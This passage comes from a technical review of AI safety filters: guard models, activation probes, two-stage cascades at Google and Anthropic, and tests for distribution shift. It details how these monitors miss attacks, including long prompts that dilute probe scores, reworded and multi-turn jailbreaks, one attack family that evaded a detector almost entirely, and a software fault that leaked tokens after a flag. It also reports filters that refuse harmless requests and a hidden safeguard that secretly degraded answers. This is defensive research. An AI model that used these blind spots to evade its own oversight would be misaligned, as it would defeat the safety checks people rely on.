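Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on different mixtures of data and reset the threshold each time. The table shows recall on indirect requests that Gemma answered and that were not in the training data, along with false positives on two kinds of harmless prompt. The last column uses the alarming-sounding prompts from XSTest.

| Added training data | Recall | False positives, indirect wording | False positives, alarming words |
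|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

In the second and third rows, the harmless examples were ordinary prompts from chatbot users. Most of the indirectly worded examples in the third row were therefore labeled "unsafe", and the guard began to flag harmless indirect prompts. Replacing the ordinary prompts with harmless prompts written in three wordings removed nearly all of that effect. The recipe in the fourth row also raised average recall on 24 unfamiliar benchmarks from 44% to 55%.

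Adding harmless prompts that sound harmful, the obvious remedy for false positives, sharply reduced recall. It fell from 42% to 4% when Karne added 1,350 of these prompts from the OR-Bench dataset to the mixture in the second row. The prompts are mostly indirect, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe, replacing one shortcut with its opposite.

HaloGuard 1.0 applied a similar solution to languages by translating each harmful prompt together with a harmless one that shared its topic and vocabulary. This approach requires someone to identify the misleading feature first. Karne's best mixture also still produced far more false positives on alarming words than the original guard did.

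### Reasoning traces and other languages

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a filter may have to judge that text as well. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, reasoning traces and final responses in English and Chinese. The average F1 was 75.8% on prompts, 66.3% on traces and 70.5% on final responses. In one of their examples, the trace describes how to get a prohibited item past airport security, but the final response refuses to help.

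Part of the difference in F1 between prompts and traces arises because F1 tends to be higher when more cases are unsafe, and 57% of the prompts were unsafe but only 46% of the traces. For a guard with 80% recall and a 15% false positive rate, that difference alone would lower F1 by almost three points. The gap between traces and final responses is more informative because their unsafe shares are nearly equal. Three language models supplied most of the labels by majority vote, and long traces may be harder for them to label too.

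Guards differed widely, which the averages don't show. WildGuard's F1 fell from 86.4% on prompts to 59.6% on traces, while the F1 of YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best guard on traces, fell only from 88.3% to 84.3%. Traces can therefore be judged, but YuFeng-XGuard still missed 13.7% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.8% of safe ones. Under one type of attack, its F1 on traces dropped to 38.9%.

Unfamiliar length and language together caused the large drop in the PAN 2026 task described at the beginning. The training traces averaged 40 to 56 steps and were in one language, while the test traces had about five steps and covered more than 15 languages. Choosing a classifier by its validation score would have meant choosing one that did worse on the test. The classifier with the best validation score dropped to 0.448 on the test, while a simpler one based on word counts scored 0.793 in validation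 and 0.500 on the test.

The PAN entry did better with a rule based on two narrower questions: whether the request was harmful, and whether the trace contained a refusal in any of 22 languages. The rule scored 0.640, and combining it with other language-model judgments raised the score to 0.660. Both questions depend less on trace length than a judgment of the whole text does. This was one entrant's result, and because length and language changed together, it does not show which hurt performance more.

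Guards do not always perform worse in languages other than English. In Wu and colleagues' tests, all 18 guards had a higher F1 on Chinese traces than on English ones, although the two sets of prompts may differ in difficulty. How well the training data cover a language seems to matter more than how similar it is to English. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports 360 misses and 1,482 false positives on 29,053 responses in 17 languages. Since 16.6% of the responses were unsafe, the false negative rate is about 7.5% and the false positive rate about 6.1%. Both rates are probably underestimates because of how the guard's corrective data were made.

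### Harmless text that filters block

Filters also block unfamiliar but harmless text, which puts the people who write it at a disadvantage. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of bias in moderation, attributes part of the problem to the labels. In a 2019 study it describes, classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators became less likely to call a tweet offensive when they learned its likely dialect. Collecting more tweets and labelling them the same way would therefore have preserved the bias.

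*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested how five English dialects affect the safety filters of image generators. One text filter blocked harmless prompts at a rate 28.3 percentage points higher in Chicano English than in standard English. Adding a comparable number of typing errors to standard English did not reproduce the effect, which suggests these filters respond to dialect and not just to unusual spelling. The size of the effect varied, and Indian English made almost no difference. These filters check prompts for images, so the figures don't transfer directly to language models. A filter that checks only the response might avoid the problem if the base model answers in standard English, but many guards check the prompt and response together.

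Safety filters can also block harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones. The model alone refused 8%, while 26% went unanswered with an 8-billion-parameter guard, so the guard accounted for at least 18 percentage points. With the guard, 35% of 400 harmless OR-Bench prompts went unanswered.

False positive rates on ordinary traffic are lower. *PGuard* (2026) found that, on real harmless text, several versions of a streaming guard intercepted 3.7% to 5.1% of user queries and 2.3% to 2.8% of responses. These averages can hide a much higher rate for a small group. If 1% of users write in a dialect that raises their false positive rate by 28 percentage points, the overall rate rises by only 0.28 points.

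## Probes and cascades in deployed systems

A filter that interrupts 2% or 3% of harmless responses would annoy too many users of a large public service, and a guard model as large as the base model roughly doubles the cost of each response. Google and Anthropic have published designs that address these problems by scoring all traffic with a probe and a small part of it with a more expensive classifier.

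### Why companies reuse the base model's activations

A probe uses activations the base model already computes, so it adds little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

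A probe depends on one model version, and it can fail even when only the data change. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of only 63.0% on another set, with the same base model. Describing each activation by its relation to a set of reference examples raised this to 75.3%. But for probes that imitate a guard model, this method did no better than standard probes across datasets (77.9% against 78.3%).

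### From one score per token to one decision

A probe gives each token a score, but the filter needs a single decision about a prompt or response. Let s_j be the score of token j in a text of n tokens. Four common ways to combine the scores are:

Mean: S = (1/n) × Σ_j s_j

Attention: S = Σ_j exp(a_j) s_j / Σ_j exp(a_j)

Maximum: S = max_j s_j

Maximum of rolling means: S = the highest mean of s_j over any w consecutive tokens

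An attention probe learns a second number, a_j, that sets how much weight token j gets.

The table applies these rules to made-up scores. Each token in a 50-token harmful passage scores 8, ordinary tokens score −2, and the filter acts if S is above 0. The last column shows a harmless prompt in which one stray token scores 5. In the attention row, a_j is 5 higher for the harmful and stray tokens, so each weighs as much as 148 ordinary ones.

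| Rule | Harmful passage in 200 tokens | Same passage in 100,000 tokens | Harmless prompt of 100,000 tokens, one stray score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention | 7.8 | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Maximum | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means, w = 10 | 8.0 | 8.0 | −1.3 |

In the long prompt, the mean score is almost the same with or without the harmful passage. Attention gives the 50 harmful tokens as much weight as about 7,400 ordinary ones, which is enough to detect the passage in a prompt of 200 tokens but not in one of 100,000. The maximum score detects the passage at any length, but it also flags stray high-scoring tokens, and longer texts contain more of them. The rolling mean avoids these false alarms because it averages each stray token with nine ordinary neighbours.

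Typos are one possible source of stray scores. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that a typo sharply rotates the activations at the affected token and that the change fades quickly over the following tokens. This would barely affect the mean score over a long text but could affect the maximum.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their work informed the probes Google has since deployed. The training set had about 3,200 examples, all short, and only 41 were multi-turn attacks. Except where noted in the table, the researchers used no long prompts to train the probes or choose the threshold.

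The long test prompts were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues made the harmful ones by adding a harmful request to the code of several software projects, either at the start, at the end or just before the last project. The table also shows results for conversations that become harmful over several turns, for publicly known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards), and for attacks reworded by another Gemini model. The last row shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the text, rather than for a probe.

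| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Reworded attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Attention probe, scored by maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
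| Rolling probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The results match the made-up example closely. The mean and attention probes missed nearly all the long attacks. The maximum probe caught every one but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, and another probe of this kind flagged 82%. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, which uses rolling windows of ten tokens, missed few attacks and flagged few harmless prompts.

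This probe applies attention weights inside each window, so it smooths less than a plain rolling mean. If the stray token in the example had 148 times the weight of its neighbours, the window's average would be 4.6 and the filter would still act.

The attention probe's weakness would not have appeared in tests without a distribution shift. On public datasets where the training and test data came from the same source, its median AUROC was 98%, and no other design in the study scored higher.

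Adding long prompts to the training data worked slightly better than changing the probe's design, but it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of a million tokens do not fit in the processors' memory. The new design is therefore mainly a cheaper substitute for training on long prompts. It also suits this test particularly well, since the harmful request is in one place and a maximum over short windows should find it. Harm spread thinly over a long text would be harder for this design to detect.

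The 3.0% miss rate is imprecise. Almost all the published miss rates for long attacks are whole multiples of 1/231, so the test set probably had 231 long attacks, of which the selected probe missed seven. That result is compatible with a true miss rate of about 1% to 6%. Kramár and colleagues also chose this probe after comparing designs on the test data, so its reported miss rate may be slightly too low.

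A probe's error rates also depend on its threshold, which Kramár and colleagues chose to minimise a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss. When they raised that weight to fifty, the selected probe missed 10.0% of long attacks, 39.4% of multi-turn attacks and 69.6% of reworded ones. The weighting also affects whether the probe or the prompted model, Flash, has the lower overall error. Flash did with the first weighting (2.04% against 2.64%), and the probe did with the second (0.88% against 1.32%). The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash to run.

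No design solved the remaining shifts. The selected probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and more than 40% of reworded attacks. One maximum-based probe caught nearly all attacks of both kinds, but it also flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Cyberattack requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work, and the selected probe flagged 6.7% of short harmless questions that resemble attacks.

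### What monitoring inputs implies for outputs

In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues tested probes only on user inputs. They did not examine whether a probe could stop a response partway through, and they name outputs as an important direction for future work. Their error rates therefore do not directly apply to a decoding-time filter.

An input probe makes one decision about a complete text, but a probe that stops responses during generation must decide again after every token. If it uses the maximum token score, it stops the same responses it would flag once they were complete, because the maximum never falls as the text grows. If it uses the mean, it can stop a response whose mean would later have fallen back below the threshold. The activations may also differ, because the model is generating the text rather than reading someone else's. A developer would have to retrain or at least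 retest the probe on responses and choose a new threshold.

Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe can update its weighted average at each new token from a few stored numbers, without reprocessing the earlier text, so computation is not an obstacle to using one during decoding. Long context will often be a problem for output filters too, because a short response can follow a prompt of a million tokens. A filter that averages over the whole exchange would dilute the signal from the response, just as it dilutes the signal from a harmful passage in a long prompt.

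### The two-threshold cascade

In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens everything and a costlier one decides the doubtful cases. The version in the Gemini study uses two thresholds on the probe's score:

- at or below the lower threshold, let the prompt through
- between the two thresholds, let a prompted Gemini model decide
- at or above the upper threshold, flag the prompt

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a policy that sends every prompt to the larger model. They then assign prompts to the probe from both ends of its score range, always taking the step that adds the least error per call to the larger model saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the larger model is wrong.

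The best cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than either alone. The paper gives the share of prompts this cascade sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The results are promising, but most of the error bars overlap, and Kramár and colleagues found the best settings using the test data.

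### When the probe is confidently wrong

A cascade corrects the probe's mistakes only on the cases the probe sends to the second classifier. Suppose 5 of 100 familiar attacks score below the lower threshold, 25 fall between the thresholds and 70 score above the upper one. If the second classifier catches 90% of the attacks it receives, the cascade misses 7.5. Now suppose a shift moves 88 attacks below the lower threshold and leaves 10 in the middle. The cascade misses 89, and it would still miss 88 with a perfect second classifier.

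This could happen with the linear mean probe. In the example above, it gave a long prompt with a harmful passage the same score, −2.0, as one without. To send such attacks to a better classifier, the cascade would have to send nearly all long prompts, which would remove the saving. Sending uncertain cases onward helps only if the shift makes the probe uncertain.

Flash missed about half as many multi-turn and reworded attacks as the selected probe did, so it would correct many of the probe's errors if those attacks reached it. On long attacks, Flash did worse than the probe. Kramár and colleagues report the cascade's overall error but not its misses on each kind of attack, so it is unclear how much of this benefit the cascade delivered.

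A shift that makes the probe uncertain also increases computation. If the share of prompts between the thresholds grows from 8% to 40%, the second classifier must process five times as many prompts. A developer could instead use detectors like those Feng and colleagues tested on MOOD to send any unfamiliar text to the second classifier, whatever its harm score. The Swahili result suggests that this, too, could send a lot of harmless text to the second stage.

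### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's system began with separate classifiers for prompts and responses. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them on synthetic examples that language models wrote from a "constitution", a list of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers were mainly meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

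The response classifier was a fine-tuned language model that predicted, at every token, whether the *whole* response would be harmful. As in CD-FUDGE, each training prefix had the label of the finished response. The prediction gradually changed during training from the current score to the highest score so far, because stopping a response was irreversible. In use, the software stopped the response as soon as a score exceeded the threshold.

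An early version refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The developers then widened the list of permitted content, recalibrated the thresholds and made other changes. A later version focused on chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the compute required. In automated tests with jailbreaks excluded from training, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to under 5%.

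During human testing, a fault in the surrounding software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response, even though the score and threshold were correct.

### Judging a response together with its prompt

Further testing exposed a weakness in the separate classifiers, because some responses look harmless unless read with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the response in the context of the prompt as the model writes it. The new classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair.

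To cut this cost, they trained a linear probe on activations from all the base model's layers. Two changes to the training made a large difference. The first was to average the probe's logits over 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (1/16) × (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15})

A single token with a logit of 10 among fifteen with a logit of −4 gives an average of −3.1, so it does not trigger an alarm. In deployment, the probe replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number.

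The second change was to the loss. Training labels describe whole exchanges, so a harmless opening gets the label "harmful" whenever the exchange later turns harmful. If the same opening is equally common in both kinds of exchange, the ordinary loss pushes its score towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by the probe's own score:

L = Σ_t w_t × CE( y, σ(z̄_t) )

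w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_k exp(z̄_k)

Here y is the label of the exchange, σ turns a logit into a probability, and CE is cross-entropy loss. If z̄ is −4 in the opening and 4 in the harmful passage, a token in the passage gets almost 3,000 times the weight of one in the opening, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on any confident false alarm.

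A prefix that leads to harm half the time has a value of 0.5, and a forecasting scorer should output that. With this loss, Anthropic's probe instead learns to give such a prefix a low harm score until the harm appears. Its score is therefore not an estimate of value, and the probe should depend less on predicting what the base model will write next, though it still depends on that model's activations.

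On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work the developers had kept out of training, the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the two worked better than averaging two fine-tuned classifiers, whose scores were more alike. Cunningham and colleagues cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens for these tests, so the results don't cover the million-token prompts that the first Gemini probes failed on.

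### The production cascade

In the production system, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If its score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and the final score combines both:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Unlike in the Gemini cascade, the probe in this one cannot flag an exchange by itself. The classifier also scores any exchange that the probe confidently but wrongly scores as harmful, although the probe keeps more than half the weight in the combined logit. If the probe's logit is 6 and the filter acts when the combined logit is above 0, the classifier's logit must be below −7.3 to prevent a flag. As in the Gemini design, a harmful exchange that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the classifier.

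Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in a shadow deployment from December 2025 to January 2026, scoring live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting users. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% overall. At that threshold, the probe would be useless for blocking traffic on its own, but it works well for selecting exchanges for a second check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added computation for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

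Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38% and describes an 87% drop. The two figures come from different traffic, base models and lists of forbidden content, and the older one rests on only 19 additional refusals. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design and measured its refusal rate in production:

| System | Refusals in production | Computing cost relative to the rebuilt older system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries |
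|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two fine-tuned classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8% | 0.0088 |
| Production system with probe | 0.050% | 3.5% | 0.0051 |

In this comparison, refusals fell by about a third, although the production system refused somewhat more often than the two intermediate systems. The larger improvement was in cost.

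The first two rows also show that a threshold set on one dataset transfers imperfectly to production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In production, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Both rates were conveniently below the target, but they differed by nearly a factor of two, which could not be predicted from the WildChat setting. The systems protected different Claude models, so some of the difference may come from the traffic.

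### What human testing found

The last column of the table counts attacks that drew substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 against the rebuilt older system in 695,000 queries and one against the production system in 198,000. This difference could be due to chance. At the older system's rate, testers would find about 3.7 such attacks in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the newer designs as a group. Testers found eight such attacks on them in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the older system's rate.

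No tester in the bounty programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against the production system. Experts outside the programme found such methods against the earlier two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that regular human testing remains essential because automated tests cover too few cases.

### Later reports on Claude's classifiers

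Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with unusually strict classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the classifiers block many requests that the company considers probably harmless. A margin gives some protection against distribution shift. If the threshold is 0.3, a harmful request that would normally score 0.8 is still blocked when a shift lowers its score by 0.4. The margin doesn't help with harmful requests that score close to zero.

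The filter wrongly flags some harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered it shortly after the release.

When one of these classifiers triggers, the software sends the request to a less capable Claude model and tells the user, instead of stopping the response. A false alarm then leaves the user with a somewhat worse answer rather than none, which makes a wide margin easier to tolerate.

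After researchers at Amazon reported a way past the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Because Anthropic trained it against that technique, the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks new ones. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic changed its biology classifier in the other direction. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to the weaker model. Some of this drop comes from a new definition of what to block, so it doesn't measure how much better the classifier separates harmful from harmless requests. Neither announcement gives recall or a false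 positive rate.

The rules now also differ between users. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approved security professionals get classifiers that block less of their work. Flagging the same prompt can therefore be correct for one user and a false intervention for another, and the text alone is not enough to determine which.

### How deployed designs differ from research designs

| | Value-filtered decoding | Gemini study | Claude production system |
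|---|---|---|---|
| Text scored | Prefix with each candidate token | Prompt | Prompt and response so far |
| Meaning of the score | Chance of a safe ending | Whether the prompt seeks help with a cyberattack | Whether harm has appeared in the exchange |
| Action | Choose another token | Flag the prompt | Refuse |
| Second classifier | None | For scores between two thresholds | For scores above one threshold |

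The companies kept the frozen base model and the small scorer from controlled-decoding research but dropped most of the steering. One likely reason is that they want to intervene rarely. Value-filtered decoding changed 17% of responses at its most lenient setting on one dataset, while Claude's system flagged one exchange in 2,000. A gate also avoids running the base model on every candidate token. It is practical for a gate to run a second check on the few exchanges that need one, whereas a steering filter might need one for many tokens in the same response.

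Gating also avoids the distribution shift that steering creates. But it can't turn a response in a safer direction without ending it, and every false alarm causes a visible refusal or a switch to a weaker model.

Anthropic disclosed one safeguard that would have altered generation itself. Fable 5's original system card, as quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, described a hidden restriction on using the model to develop competing frontier models. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* explains that a classifier would have detected such use and triggered a silent reduction in performance. The listed methods included changing the prompt, fine-tuning a small number of parameters, and using steering vectors (directions added to the model's activations). Anthropic estimated their reach at about 0.03%.

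This was steering in a broad sense, but it did not score candidate tokens for safety, and it was meant to make the model less useful for certain work. Hidden steering also makes errors harder to discover, because users cannot tell when a filter caused a poor answer. After criticism from researchers, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. In a later version of the system card, Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model.

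None of the other safeguards that Google and Anthropic describe in these reports chooses tokens by a safety score. Production systems can alter token choice, so that is not the obstacle. Anthropic announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that future Claude models will mark their text so that software can later estimate whether Claude wrote it. Raschka explains that such a watermark uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to bias which token the software picks. This takes far less computation than estimating how each candidate would affect the safety of the response. Cunningham and colleagues list feeding classifier signals into sampling as a direction for future work.

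## Testing for shift before release and detecting it in live traffic

Two of Anthropic's classifiers had the same refusal rate on public conversations but quite different rates in production. Developers can find some of these differences before release by deliberately testing on data that differ from the training data. The rest appear only in live traffic, where responses are usually unlabelled.

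### Holding out whole sources

Developers usually shuffle their labelled examples and set some aside for testing. The test examples come from the same sources as the training examples, so they contain the same shortcuts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect with linear probes that detect harmful requests and attacks, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. With random splits, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin trained the probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four base models, the two kinds of test differed by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

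Eleven of the datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe can get the label right just by recognising the dataset. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the model's activations with up to 96.6% accuracy. These shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, since removing 14 features that seemed tied to particular datasets barely changed the AUROC. Leaving out a dataset also removes useful training examples, which would lower the result even if the probe used no shortcuts. The lower figure is still the better forecast of performance on live traffic, which also comes from a source missing from the training data.

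The kind of test also affects which scorer looks best. In *Geometry-Lite* (2026), safety probes with optimised decision boundaries largely lost their advantage over simpler probes based on each class's average activations when the test benchmark was left out of training. *Latent Undertow* reports that accuracy varied much more across held-out datasets, with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, than across random splits, where it was about one point. A developer who compares two scorers on a single held-out dataset will therefore learn little about which is better.

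The threshold also needs to be checked on separate sources of prompts. *Beyond AUROC* set an attack detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated set of instructions. At that threshold, the detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the base model. *Gate AI* (2026), a product evaluation, describes a simple check that finds the threshold giving the target false positive rate on each source separately and reports how widely these thresholds vary. If English small talk needs a threshold of 0.62 and fiction needs 0.91, for example, no single threshold will give the target rate on both.

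A test that can reveal shift therefore uses training, threshold-setting and test data from different sources. It also holds out whole categories, as in the table.

| Hold out | How to split the data | Failure this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Put all translations of a prompt on the same side | A guard treats an unfamiliar script as a sign of harm |
| Lengths | Test on texts longer and shorter than any in training | A probe's average dilutes a short harmful passage |
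| Response models | Test on responses by a model that wrote none of the training responses | Scores depend on one model's way of refusing |
| Harm types | Search the training data for stray examples of the type and remove them | A guard passes all insecure code |

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, trained predictors of program correctness on one programming language and tested them on another. They split the data cleanly by assigning each problem to either training or testing for all three languages, so a problem seen in Python during training could not reappear in Java during testing. They also found that a predictor can transfer well between benchmarks by recognising hard problems, even if it can hardly distinguish good solutions from bad ones to the same problem. A safety scorer might likewise detect harmful prompts rather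 than harmful responses, so the test data should include safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) takes this further by using pairs of texts that are identical except for the words that decide the label. The paper's stated reason is that a classifier that ignores word order can often predict the labels in public safety datasets.

If a filter acts during generation, the test should also count its interventions over whole responses. If the filter steers the model's output, the test should include prefixes generated under that steering.

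### An average that hides a failed group

The table shows results from *Beyond AUROC* for one detector that reads Llama-3-8B's activations. It covers seven families of published attacks, labeled here by letter, with 500 prompts each. The researchers had set the detector's threshold on real users' prompts, and the false positive rate was 3.2%.

| Attack family | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.984 | 95.6% |
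| B | 0.991 | 95.2% |
| C | 0.976 | 87.6% |
| D | 0.960 | 86.2% |
| E | 0.956 | 82.8% |
| F | 0.975 | 75.2% |
| G | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Average | 0.966 | 74.7% |

The detector had an average AUROC of 0.966 and an average recall of 75%, but it caught only one of the 500 prompts in family G. Without that family, the average recall would be 87%. The average also gives each family equal weight. If 90% of attacks came from family G, recall would be about 9%.

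Reporting AUROC for each family would not have exposed the failure either, because 0.918 still looks good. Suppose all the prompts in a family get nearly the same score, and this score is higher than those of 91.8% of harmless prompts. The AUROC is then 0.918, but a threshold that only 5% of harmless prompts reach will miss every prompt in the family. Something like this happened with the same family on Llama-2, where recall was 11% at a false positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. Developers therefore need to report recall for each group at the threshold they intend to use.

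### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose that a filter catches all 300 harmful responses in a test of a new language. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would still have a 4.9% chance of this result (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times). With 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only miss rates above about 1%. For n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

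| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a few failures raise the limit considerably. Three misses in 300 trials are compatible with a miss rate of about 2.6%.

Each group needs its own trials, so showing a miss rate below 1% in each of ten languages takes at least 3,000 harmful responses. Small groups give imprecise estimates. If a filter catches 45 of 50 harmful responses, its recall could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. If a developer calculates upper limits on the miss rate for 20 groups, about one of them may be too low by chance.

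The formula assumes independent trials, but the 500 prompts in family G all contain the same underlying request, so they are closer to one trial than to 500. The researchers then built 850 prompts of the same kind with different requests. Recall on these prompts was 0.7% for Llama-3, which confirmed the failure.

### Why failures in live traffic are silent

When a filter misses a harmful response, the software records an ordinary pass, and the user who wanted the response has little reason to report it. The number of flags may barely change when recall falls by more than half, as in the earlier example of a million exchanges. Users do complain about false interventions, but the logs alone don't show which flags were wrong.

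Operators can watch the distribution of scores instead. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the most recent scores with a fixed set of reference scores and finds the largest gap between them:

D = max over s of | share of recent scores ≤ s − share of reference scores ≤ s |

Suppose all 100 reference scores are below 0.2. If 30 of the latest 100 prompts score above 0.8 and the other 70 score at or below 0.2, the share at or below 0.2 is 100% for the reference set and 70% for the latest prompts, so D, the gap between them, is 0.30. An alarm goes off when D exceeds a threshold. The latest scores form a sliding window that moves forward one prompt at a time.

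### An experiment with four classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this method on two small fine-tuned classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five other sources: reworded harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish, long texts with a harmful passage, public jailbreak prompts, and prompts from an automated attack. The first 100 or 200 scores in each stream served as the reference.

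Each stream involves hundreds of overlapping comparisons, so a threshold suited to a single comparison would cause too many false alarms. Leong ran 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest D in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima.

The experiment had 800 runs, with 20 random versions of each combination at two window sizes. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the shift and a matching stream without a shift set off no alarm. The method detected 86.8% of shifts, and with windows of 100 scores it took 39.7 prompts on average. Every shifted stream set off an alarm at some point, but the other 13.2% of runs failed because the alarm came before the shift or the matching stream also set one off.

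The delay depended on the classifier and the source of the prompts. For the classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, the delay averaged 28 prompts when they were reworded and 37 when they came from automated attacks. For Llama Guard, the averages were 70 and 28. An operator therefore can't assume that a delay measured on one classifier will apply to another.

Leong cautions that the test detects a changed mix of traffic, not a loss of accuracy, because the new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless. A classifier that scored every harmful prompt correctly would set off the alarm soonest, while one that gave harmful prompts the same scores as harmless ones would never set it off, though this is the failure an operator most needs to discover. Harmless text can also set off the alarm. The software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless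 filler in two-thirds of the long texts, and these streams still set off alarms.

### Mixed traffic and slow changes

Ordinary traffic varies more than the harmless prompts in these streams. When Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including code, fiction and longer conversations, the DeBERTa classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalculating the alarm threshold on the mixed prompts lowered the rate to 2.6%. This remedy is simple, but the operator must repeat it as the normal mix changes, and each time risks including a harmful shift in the new reference.

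Small shifts are harder to detect because the new prompts make up little of each window. In a simulation, the KS test detected 80% of shifts only when about 20% of prompts came from the new source. A rise from one harmful prompt in 10,000 to one in 1,000 would be far too small for it to detect. A CUSUM test, which adds up small excesses over time, took about 930 prompts to detect a shift affecting 4% of prompts. Its behaviour on mixed traffic is unclear, because one run had a false alarm rate near 100% and another run of nominally the same experiment had 6.6%.

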